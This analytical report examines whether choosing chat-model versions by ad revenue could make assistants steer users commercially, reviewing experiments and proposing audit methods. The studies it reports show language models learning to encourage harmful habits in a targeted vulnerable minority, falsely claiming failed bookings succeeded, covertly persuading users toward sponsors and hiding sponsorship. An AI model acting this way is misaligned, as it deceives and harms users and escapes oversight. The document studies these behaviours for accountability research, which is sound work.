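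Qwen's sales result also fits poorly with the idea of a trade-off between honesty and sales, because its misrepresentation rose by 57% with almost no gain in sales. Fine-tuning on any sales pitches, whether or not customers liked them, might have made the model exaggerate more. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would have tested this explanation, but the main comparisons are with models that didn't get this fine-tuning.

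The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where misleading messages rose from about 17 to 41, and to 49 with text feedback. Llama's misleading messages became less common on the same task. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic details instead of a biography. On average, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18%, as did populist rhetoric in elections, by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change.

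Real people's preferences were close to those of the simulated customers. In 925 comparisons, they chose the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time, against 55.9% in the simulation. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. None of them spent money or received a product that didn't match its description, such as the watch case that wasn't silicone. Real customers can check claims and punish false ones, as the paper acknowledges, so simulated buyers may reward deception more than a market would.

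The experiments show that misleading claims can become more common when customers' choices are the only criterion, even if nobody asks for such claims. The size of the increase, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the model and the audience.

### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback closer to a chat assistant's thumbs-up button. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its makers had already trained to be safe. Simulated users talked with the model and rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process with the updated model.

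The experiment had four settings and 128,000 different opening situations. Users asked for support with a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice about trying something harmful for the first time, or views on politics. Before training, the baseline model behaved well apart from some of its advice about harmful actions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users' harmful habits. In the booking setting, where the booking tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

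At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made the setting about harmful habits more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from background information in the conversation, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background information included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

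A hypothetical example shows how this behaviour raises the average score. Suppose appropriate advice scores +1 with an ordinary user and −1 with one of the 2%, while encouragement scores the reverse. Giving everyone appropriate advice averages 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else appropriate advice averages 1.00, although it differs from giving everyone appropriate advice in only one conversation in 50.

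An average can hide the same pattern in a revenue test. Model B's 3% gain in the camping case could have come entirely from a 150% rise in revenue from 2% of users. However, training on feedback can teach a model to target those users, while a launch test can only select a version that already does.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which reduced the bad behaviour in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about completed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers instead mixed in conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the total, the model encouraged harmful habits nearly as much as before but often scored better on standard safety tests. Those tests, which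 measured sycophancy and toxic language, showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

The booking result suggests a risk in screening versions before a live test. Reviewers may remove the obvious faults but leave subtler behaviour, such as commercial steering, which the test could then reward.

The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated, and the researchers wrote a tendency to reward bad advice into the prompts for these users. Conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to produce clear results, so the study doesn't show whether a model would learn to steer someone gradually.

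Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which made the paper's general warning more credible. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out a vulnerable minority, so the update isn't evidence of targeting.

### Telling a model to favour sponsors

A model can influence a sale by how it describes the choices, without lying or offering anything unrequested. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured the size of this effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books and picked one to receive. The software randomly labelled a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

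About 400 people used each of five interfaces. One was a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the page. The other four were chat assistants, each running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Detection in the table is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored, averaged over all participants. Participants who noticed no bias counted as zero.

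| Interface | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Sponsored choices differed little between search and chat, and the 4.4-point gap was not statistically significant. Instructing the model to persuade produced the large increase. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also reduced sponsored choices by a third, so the 61.2% figure and the detection rate below 10% describe different groups of people.

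The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. The measured reduction was 5.7 points, with standard errors consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The comparison is also a little less secure because the labelled group took part in a February experiment and the unlabelled group in a separate one in January.

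The persuading models praised the sponsored books and undersold the others. They attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and were more likely to describe them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of only three percentage points. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had hedged about the alternatives. But the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this link may not be causal.

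Participants seemed content with what they had chosen. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups but barely changed in the search group.

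Participants made a single choice of a book they didn't have to pay for. Expensive purchases might make people more careful, and repeated conversations could build either trust or suspicion. The models also had explicit instructions and information about which books were sponsored. ChatGPT's answering model doesn't normally have information about which ads will appear, so selecting versions by revenue could not train it to undersell a particular sponsor's rivals. Such selection could favour general habits that make people more willing to buy, such as describing free alternatives unenthusiastically.

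The experiment is most useful for showing how much a model's wording can influence people without their noticing. Even the model that hid its intent raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points over neutral chat. A version that raised them by a relative 3%, the size of B's revenue gain, would bring the rate from the neutral 26.8% to only 27.6%. Detecting that change would take about 49,000 people in each group, and participants would be even less likely to notice it.

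### How models handle conflicts of interest

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied how models respond to an instruction to favour sponsors, without using real customers. In most of their tests, a model ran a flight-booking service. Its system prompt suggested favouring certain airlines but didn't require it, and the sponsored airlines changed at random between trials. The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

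Researchers identified seven ways in which a company's interest could conflict with a customer's. A model might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored product, or describe one too favourably. It might hide the sponsorship or an unfavourable detail such as the price. It might also send the customer to a paid service for a task the model could do itself, or recommend a service likely to cause harm.

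In the basic test, the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

Other tests ranked the models differently. When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. But it never advertised a study service to a student who wanted help with a maths problem, while Claude did so in 25% of replies and Grok in 47%. All the models still tried to solve the problem. When someone in financial trouble asked for advice, Claude recommended a sponsored payday lender at most 1% of the time, while every other model did so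 at least 60% of the time. A company that measured only one of these behaviours could easily misjudge how commercial a version of its model was.

The models often left out facts about the flights, though they didn't misstate any. When they brought up an unrequested sponsored flight, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the amount of money at stake. They varied the airline's commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, then fitted this formula:

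log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price)/wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models gave some weight to the customer's cost but responded inconsistently to the commission. Their bias toward sponsors therefore came mainly from the suggestion in the prompt and depended little on how much the company would earn. Under selection by revenue, by contrast, the company would respond to earnings, and the model would need no information about them.

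The study's main weakness is its explicit prompting, since a high rate may reflect obedience rather than commercial leanings. Somewhat reassuringly, two rewordings of the prompt made no significant difference. When the prompt told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Some figures also conflict, so the broad differences between models are more reliable than any single rate. For example, the paper's text gives Claude's rate of suggesting unrequested sponsored flights as 28% to 50%, while its table gives 56% to 90%.

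*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up with 12 models, found that customers can protect themselves from this kind of bias by asking for a comparison. Adding a short request for one to the customer's message cut GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while the best change to the system prompt only lowered it to 26%. But asking for a comparison is not a general defence against commercial steering. In the camping case, model B itself offers a comparison of tents, and a user who accepts gives the ad system another turn to sell.

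### The missing experiment

None of these studies used ad revenue to choose among finished versions of a chat model while keeping revenue out of training. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have done so either, although several come close in some respects.

The experiment closest to revenue-measured A/B testing is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026). A language model changed the prompts of trading agents, and the market determined which prompts survived. The researchers set no target for the prompts, and the agents had no information about the selection. The prompts still evolved toward undesirable behaviour. This is good evidence that selection can produce such behaviour on its own, but the agents were competing in a simulated market, not answering people's questions beside ads.

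In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work learned whether they had won or lost and then revised their strategies. In the baseline condition, nobody told them to deceive or to be honest, but the prompt asked them to work out how to "maximize your utility". The agents were therefore pursuing success themselves, whereas in the camping case only the company was pursuing revenue.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) comes closest on measurement. It describes randomized tests of a sales agent, Javo, on live websites, with revenue per visitor as the outcome. One comparison swaps Javo for a general-purpose model and keeps the interface, system prompt and tools the same, so any difference must come from the weights. The tests also track returns, cancellations, unsupported claims and complaints. But Javo's developers trained it on sales conversations, and the comparison is between two models,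 rather than a repeated choice among many. Zuo and colleagues measured ad revenue in their Copilot test but changed only the ad system.

An experiment to fill the gap would start several lineages from one chat model and keep the ad system fixed. In each round, engineers would make four new versions of the model in each lineage by means unrelated to revenue, such as rewording the system prompt or fine-tuning on different random samples of helpful conversations. Each version would talk to a large group of users, with ads beside its replies. In half of the lineages, the version that earned the most would become the parent of the next four. In the other half, the parent would be picked at random. Revenue would never enter the training or the prompts. After 12 rounds, raters who didn't know which lineage a conversation came from would count the offers, product mentions and ad-eligible turns. The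 two halves would differ only in how parents were chosen, so a consistent difference in these counts would be the effect of choosing by revenue.

The random lineages would also supply the baseline that is hard to find in a real company. Qiu and Mei define the influence of a commercial intervention π on a product x as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

For given user preferences u and context c, this is the probability that the user ends up with x, by recommendation or choice, with the intervention, minus the probability without it. In this experiment, π would be the rule of choosing by revenue, and the random lineages would provide the second probability.

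A single pair of lineages would show very little. With the illustrative figures used earlier, 12 rounds of selection shift a trait by 2.6 standard deviations, while chance typically moves it by 3.5. Under the usual sizing rule, the experiment would need about 29 lineages in each half. With four versions per lineage and a million users per version, each round would need 232 million people, nearly a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users.

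Outside researchers would have to begin with simulated users. If they had enough of them to make measurement noise negligible, 14 lineages in each half would be enough. It would be harder to make the simulated users change the subject, click on ads and lose patience as real people do. El and Zou found that simulated customers predicted people's taste in sales pitches well, but that is a much simpler task. Researchers could check the result by testing the final versions from both halves on real volunteers. That test would require far fewer people if they counted ad-eligible turns instead of revenue.

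## When ad revenue agrees with users' interests and when it does not

One reasonable defence of choosing chat models by ad revenue is that an assistant earns nothing from people who have stopped using it. If a version annoys or misleads people, they will leave or stop clicking, revenue will fall, and the company will reject that version out of self-interest. On this view, a revenue test is harmless and may even be useful, because it records what people do instead of what they say in a survey.

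### The case for trusting revenue

People use a product less when its advertising is bad. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering about 10 million users, and found that people avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads there.

Users also respond to how well ads suit them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. For one group, the extension replaced targeted ads with ads that Facebook had picked for other people. This group clicked on fewer ads and in the long run spent 13% less time on Facebook. Better-targeted ads can therefore help both users and the company, and a revenue test would favour them.

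For another group, the extension hid 82% of the ads, but their time on Facebook rose by only 6%, so ads don't seem to bother most users much. In simulations based on these results, an ad-funded Facebook made about as much profit as a subscription-funded one and left users better off, because people are much more sensitive to prices than to ads. This counts in favor of ads in ChatGPT, which help pay for a service that many people could not or would not buy.

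However, the simulations hold content quality constant, and choosing a different answering model can change the quality of the answers. Users' low sensitivity to ads also weakens the defence. If removing four fifths of the ads barely increases use, adding more will barely reduce it, so users put little pressure on the company by leaving.

A company can use measures of users' experience alongside revenue to improve a feature. Bing (2013) described a test of extra links in search results that raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement, probably because the links took up too much space. Engineers responded by showing fewer ads per search to make room. The feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

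The defence also depends on competition, because dissatisfied users need somewhere else to go. People can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude in minutes, although they may lose ChatGPT's stored memory of them. But competition can also encourage flattery, because flattery can keep users. OpenAI responded to Google's gains in late 2025 partly by making more use of the kind of user feedback that had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

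Without close rivals, a company can make its product worse without losing revenue. An internal Google study found that this was true of the company's search results. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the court in that antitrust case treated the finding as evidence of monopoly power.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about trust

OpenAI's evidence that ads haven't harmed trust is encouraging but limited. In March 2026, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics," improving ad relevance, and low rates of people dismissing ads. But ads had been running for only about six weeks, and OpenAI did not define the trust metrics, give a sample size, or describe a comparison group.

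The missing numbers matter because "no impact" can mean that a study was too small to detect one. Suppose OpenAI surveyed 10,000 people with ads and 10,000 without, and 70% of those without ads said they trusted ChatGPT. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.65 percentage points, so a real fall of one point would usually go undetected. With a million people in each group, the same fall would be easy to detect.

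Even an excellent comparison of trust between users with and without ads would not test the choice of answering models. Both groups would presumably be talking to the same models, so a difference in trust would come from seeing ads. If OpenAI had chosen a model partly for its ad revenue, the answers would change for both groups, and the comparison would not detect it.

### Two cases from search engines

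*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that raised revenue by showing some users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked better than the results.

Microsoft's executives had made revenue per search and Bing's share of all searches two of their main long-term goals. To explain why experiments shouldn't aim directly at the number of searches, Kohavi and colleagues split it into three factors:

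searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't show whether a version attracts new users. More searches per session may mean that people are struggling, where a session is a burst of activity that ends after 30 minutes without a search. More sessions per user is a better sign, because satisfied people come back. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its launch rule. Kohavi and colleagues advised against using revenue per user without other constraints.

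In a chat assistant, the commercial version of this problem would be an incomplete answer that leads to a follow-up question and a second ad. Sessions per user would be a useful check but wouldn't be enough on its own, because sycophancy can also raise it. HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, reportedly brought people back more often.

Google studied a slower effect called ad blindness, in which people who have seen poor ads become less likely to click on later ones. To measure it, engineers showed two groups different ads, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned while the ads differed.

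To track this learning, the engineers added a third group, made up of different people each day, who saw the new ads but had mostly seen the old ones until then. Comparing them with people who had seen the new ads for weeks showed how much the longer exposure had changed clicking. Across ten changes to the ad system, the effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off along an exponential curve. With an illustrative time constant of 60 days, only 11% of the eventual change would have occurred by day 7, and 78% by day 90.

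The quality of the ads people had seen drove the effect. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and later reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction benefited both users and the business. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" may hold in short tests but is misguided in the long run.

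Google's experience with ads is the best historical evidence that long-run revenue can protect users. But it did so because Google's engineers spent years measuring a loss that ordinary tests missed, and because the harm came from ads that people could learn to ignore. Chat users can't easily learn to ignore a slight commercial bias in the answers.

Google apparently didn't rely on revenue to protect its search results either. In May 2025 posts quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, search engineer Ryan Moulton wrote that people working on search don't even see revenue numbers. He said Google understood that changing the ranking to influence revenue would hurt the product and, in the long term, the company. If this one engineer's account is right, Google protected long-run revenue partly by keeping revenue out of ranking decisions.

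### A gain after seven days and a loss after a year

Suppose a new version of an assistant earns 5% more per active user than the old version but loses 0.3% of its remaining users each week. For simplicity, the old version loses none. Each group in the test starts with a million people, and the old version earns two cents per person, or $20,000, a week. In week n, the new version earns 1.05 × 0.997ⁿ⁻¹ times as much as the old one.

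| Week | Revenue in that week, compared with the old version | Total revenue so far, compared with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | +5.0% |
| 13 | +1.3% | +3.1% |
| 26 | −2.6% | +1.2% |
| 52 | −9.9% | −2.6% |

In a 7-day test, the new version earns $1,000 more than the old one. Over a year, the old version earns $1.04 million and the new one about $27,500 less. The new version falls behind in weekly revenue in week 18 and in total revenue in week 34, so it would still be ahead in a six-month test that compared total revenue.

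A guardrail metric might not help. If 80% of users normally return the next week, a test with a million people per group can detect a 0.3% fall in that rate, but the new version would still pass a launch rule that allows a 0.5% fall.

The steady loss of users is an assumption, but an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, shows that reactions to ads can take many months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how almost 35 million listeners were assigned to hear different numbers of ads for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. The effect on listening was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown. At the same ratio, a 2% fall in use after a month would become a 6% fall in the long run. A version that earned 5% more per unit of use would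 then bring in 2.9% more revenue after a month but eventually 1.3% less.

Such delays vary by product. In the Facebook experiment, the effect of hiding ads stayed about the same for 19 weeks. Pandora's ads interrupt the music, while Facebook users can scroll past theirs. ChatGPT's ads appear below the answers, so users may react to them more as they do to Facebook's ads than to Pandora's. Users could react more slowly to a change in the answers, because they need time to discover that advice was bad.

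### Harm that doesn't reduce revenue

A longer test helps only when harm to users takes time to reduce revenue. Even a company that could perfectly measure revenue over ten years would still favour a harmful version if the harm never made people leave, use the assistant less or click on fewer ads.

Users can be satisfied with a recommendation that harms them because they don't notice the harm. Someone who asks for help editing photos and is told to buy a $60 program may be happy with it and never find out that a free one would have met their needs. In the Kindle experiment, people whom a chatbot had steered toward sponsored books were about as likely to keep their book as everyone else until they learned which books were sponsored. Users in a launch test never get that information, so their satisfaction can't reflect it.

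A test can also miss harm to users when the harm to each person is small. Suppose a version leads the average user to waste one extra dollar a year. Across a billion users, that comes to $1 billion a year, as much as OpenAI's whole ad business in August 2026. Few people would give up a useful assistant over a dollar. Even if one user in 10,000 did, a test would need about 400 million people in each group to detect the loss, assuming the same 80% return rate.

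Averages can also hide large harms to a few people. A version could earn its extra revenue from the most easily influenced users, like the 2% whom the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target. If satisfaction in a group that small fell by ten points on a hundred-point scale, the average across all users would fall by only 0.2 points. Some of these people may depend heavily on the assistant, which would make them the least likely to leave.

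Long-run revenue is most reliable as a measure of problems that users notice, dislike and can escape. These include slow replies, irrelevant ads and obvious sales talk, but not a model's slight preference for paid products.

### A model of advertising and subscriptions

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models the long-run argument as a repeated game between one user and one "generative engine", a service such as ChatGPT that writes answers to questions. The user asks a question, and the engine chooses whether to include an ad in its reply. The user then reads the reply or turns to an alternative, such as a rival engine.

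The probability that the user reads the reply is eᵛ/(eᵛ + eʷ), where v is the value of the reply to the user and w is the value of the alternative, so the chance is even when the two values are equal. Each ad-free reply the user reads adds to a stock of good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually to subscribe. Each reply with an ad adds to a stock of ad exposure, which makes the user more likely to leave for good.

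The engine maximizes its total expected earnings, counting later earnings for less. It should show an ad when

p × R ≥ β × (F₀ − F₁)

Here p is the probability that the user reads a reply with an ad, and R is the ad revenue if they do. F₀ is the engine's expected future earnings from the user after a reply without an ad, and F₁ is the same quantity after a reply with an ad. The discount factor β is the present value of a dollar earned one period later.

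For example, suppose p is 0.9 and an ad is worth three cents, so showing it earns 2.7 cents on average. If an ad-free reply would add four cents to future earnings and β is 0.95, its long-run advantage is worth 3.8 cents, and the engine should leave the ad out. An ad worth five cents would earn 4.5 cents on average, so the engine should include it.

The rule favours ad-free replies when users strongly dislike ads and when engines give more weight to the future. It also favours them when rivals are stronger, but this result depends partly on the assumption that competition increases the long-run advantage of going without ads.

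Zhang and colleagues then simulated 500 users over 20 periods. An engine that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. Switching to ad-free replies later did not fully make up for the early ads. These simulations illustrate the theory but don't measure how real users behave. Total earnings were also sometimes higher when ads were less profitable, which is puzzling. If nothing else changed, an engine with an optimal policy couldn't lose from more profitable ads, since it could make the same choices as before and earn more from each ad.

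The model's biggest limitation here is that the engine chooses only whether to add an ad, not how good its answers are. The user's questions also come from a fixed distribution that earlier replies can't affect, so the engine in the model can't steer the user toward commercial questions.

The conclusion would change if the engine could also steer users by writing replies that led to more questions about products. If users didn't notice the steering, it would not reduce their future use, and an engine following the same logic would choose such a reply whenever it brought in any extra revenue. In the model, a company has good reasons to limit ads that users dislike, but those reasons don't apply to undetectable changes in the answers.

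### Whether subscription companies face the same pressure

Companies funded by subscriptions also want people to keep using their assistants, and they can harm users in the process. OpenAI chose HH when ChatGPT had no ads. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, a critical essay from the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, dfewer concedes that a user-funded service has reason to satisfy people just "enough to keep them paying". Without ads, companies would still have an incentive to flatter users or make them dependent.

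The incentives differ in what they reward.

| What the company measures | Good ways to raise it | Bad ways to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Giving answers worth coming back for | Flattering users or encouraging dependence |
| Upgrades | Making the paid plan more useful | Making the free plan worse |
| Ad revenue | Helping people find things they want to buy | Steering people toward purchases they don't need |

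Subscription revenue mostly doesn't depend on the subject of a conversation. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether they ask about grief or running shoes. Extra messages use computing power that the company pays for, so it has some reason to answer quickly and completely. Only ad revenue gives the company a direct reason to prefer the conversation about shoes.

A company that earns money from both ads and subscriptions has mixed incentives. At Pandora, hearing more ads led more people to buy the ad-free subscription, so annoying ads can bring in both ad and subscription revenue. Zhang and colleagues similarly assume in the main part of their paper that ad exposure brings a user closer to subscribing, although an appendix assumes the opposite.

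If OpenAI chose which versions to launch by total revenue, upgrades would currently matter much more than ads. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, while the average ChatGPT user brings in about one dollar a year from ads. A 3% gain in ad revenue is therefore worth three cents per user per year, the same as one additional subscriber for every 8,000 users. A version that earned more from ads but slightly reduced upgrades would usually lose. Ad revenue would strongly influence the choice only if the company weighted it separately, if a team had its own ad target, or if the versions won equally many subscribers.

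### The pledge not to optimize for time spent

Critics of OpenAI's pledge on time spent doubt that the company can keep it or that outsiders could tell if it didn't. In a January 2026 Bloomberg column reposted by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson argued that making ChatGPT slightly more charming could increase use, and that the company could easily justify the change internally as making it friendlier. She pointed out that Meta reported an 8% rise in engagement and a 22% rise in ad revenue in the second quarter of 2025. These figures don't show how much of the extra revenue came from engagement, since ad prices and targeting also matter. Her argument that outsiders couldn't detect a broken pledge is stronger, because they can't see which measures decided a launch.

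dfewer objects that OpenAI's principles describe its present approach without committing it to the same approach later. In his cynical reading of the pledge, OpenAI will maintain quality only to the point where making the product worse would drive users away in large numbers. This describes the limit of the protection that long-run revenue can give, but the essay offers no evidence that OpenAI is following such a strategy.

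The pledge is still valuable because time spent is a poor measure of helpfulness, and giving it up removes an easy excuse for padded answers and needless questions. Daily time per user fell in spring 2026, which is consistent with OpenAI keeping its word, though people may have used ChatGPT less for other reasons.

Bing's bug also supports the pledge, because the extra searches were a sign of failure. A similar promise at Microsoft would have removed one reason to welcome the bug, but the 30% rise in revenue would still have been a reason to welcome it.

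## How selection by revenue could be detected

Only a company's own staff can see which measures decided a launch. The most useful record would be a launch log of every version the company tested, including the ones it rejected. For each version, the log would give the live-test results and a score for commercial steering, such as the share of replies that end with an offer to compare products. A log of only the released versions could show that the assistant had become more commercial, but not whether the launch decisions had contributed.

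### Separating choice from training

Suppose the current release ends 10% of its replies with an offer. Engineers build four candidates with rates of 9%, 10%, 12% and 13%, and the company releases the one with 12%. The rate has risen by two percentage points. One point came from training, which raised the average candidate's rate to 11%, and the other came from choosing a candidate above that average.

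The *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, is a general form of this bookkeeping:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a candidate's rate of offers, and w is 1 if the company releases that candidate and 0 if not. A bar means an average over the round, so w̄ is 1/4. Δz̄ is the change in the average rate from one round to the next, and Δz is the change in rate from a version to the candidates engineers build from it. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if released versions tend to make more offers than the rest. In the example, the covariance is (12 − 11)/4, or 0.25, and dividing it by w̄ gives the one point due to choice. If the next four candidates average 11.5%, half a point below the version they came from, the training part is −0.5, and the average has risen from 11% to 11.5%.

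The equation is an identity, so it can't predict the next round. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows why it is still useful. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones, and songs became simpler in all three of his scenarios. In the first, simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners picked teachers at random but forgot some details. In the third, complicated songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed this advantage. The three trends look almost identical, and only the equation's two parts distinguish them.

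A rise in commercial offers could have the same three explanations. The launch rule may favour offers, the annotation guidelines may encourage them, or the guidelines may encourage them so strongly that the rate rises even though the company usually releases candidates with fewer offers than average.

The training part can still contain the effects of earlier selection. If managers rewrite the guidelines because a high-earning version made many offers, the resulting offers count as training in the equation. An auditor would therefore also need to know why the recipe changed. The choice part can be positive for reasons other than revenue, such as users liking the offers.

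*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that the total change can be divided in more than one way. Suppose the next candidates keep only 80% of the winner's one-point lead. The standard equation gives +1 for choice and −0.2 for training, while an alternative form gives +0.8 for choice and 0 for training. An auditor should pick one form before looking at the data.

### How many launches an audit would need

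In the earlier worked example, choosing the highest earner of four candidates shifted a trait by an expected 0.216 standard deviations a round. An auditor would look for this shift by averaging, over many rounds, the difference between the winner's trait and the round's mean. But even if the winner were picked at random, that difference would have a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/4), or 0.87, in a single round.

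After t rounds, the standard error of the average is 0.87/√t. The expected shift equals two standard errors when t = (2 × 0.87/0.216)², or about 64 rounds. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, about five a year, that would take 13 years. Even then, the auditor would have only about a 50% chance of a result above two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 126 rounds. Weekly prompt tests would reach 64 rounds in 15 months, but their reliability in the earlier example was only 0.19. At that reliability, the auditor would need about 840 weekly tests, or 16 years.

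With these numbers, an auditor who scores the rejected candidates needs 64 rounds. An auditor who has only the released versions needs about 86, and has to assume that training by itself doesn't push the trait in either direction. The main benefit of scoring the rejected candidates is avoiding that assumption.

Checking the log is a much faster way to test whether revenue affects the decisions. If it doesn't, the highest earner of four candidates should win about a quarter of the time, and five such wins in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024 sequences. The result would be ambiguous if the highest earners were also the most popular with users, so the informative rounds are those in which the candidates with the highest revenue and the highest satisfaction are different, or in which satisfaction is tied.

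Reading the launch rule is even more direct. A written rule that ranks tied versions by revenue per user is evidence from the first launch, before any trait has had time to change. An auditor with access to the records should also check the test dashboards and the notes on each decision for signs of an unwritten rule or a stand-in for revenue, such as ads seen per user. Employees revealed that users' daily returns had counted in favour of HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which nobody could have worked out from its flattery alone.

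### Measuring commercial steering

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes a way to measure changes in a model's behaviour that would suit both a launch log and an outside test. The tester first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Next, the tester fine-tunes copies of the model on known amounts of an unwanted behaviour and checks how the score changes. If a later test finds no change, the tester states how large a change it could have missed. To measure commercial steering, the tester could fine-tune the copies on conversations in which 0%, 5% or 10% of replies end with an offer to compare products.

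Kaplan tried the method on two small open models, using medical advice that was partly correct and partly harmful in subtle ways. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better AI judge would have. One average score across all kinds of questions would have missed the shift, because only some traits changed.

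One of the models, which could reason before answering, gave answers that looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. When reasoning was switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Reasoning may not hide commercial habits in this way, but a steering test should be run with reasoning both on and off, since operators often shorten or disable it to save money.

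### Replaying the same conversations

Outsiders could look for steering by sending the same opening messages to each new version of a chat model. A second language model would play the user for the next 10 or 20 turns, and the testers would count how often the conversation turned to things people can buy.

The openings have to stay the same because the mix of real conversations varies. In *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports that 5.76% of 725,219 stored conversations had a commercial label. Across three source batches, the share ranged from 4.87% to 6.35%, a 30% difference relative to the lowest. The steering in the earlier example raised the ad-eligible share by only 10%, which a change in the mix could easily hide. Tannenbaum works for Javo, which sells sales agents for websites, and the labels came with the data, so the overall share is uncertain.

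If 5.76% of replayed conversations turned commercial under the old version, detecting a 10% relative rise would take about 26,000 conversations per version by the usual sample-size rule. Automated testers could run that many, which is too many for people copying messages by hand. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial users, using 56 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT in half of these conversations.

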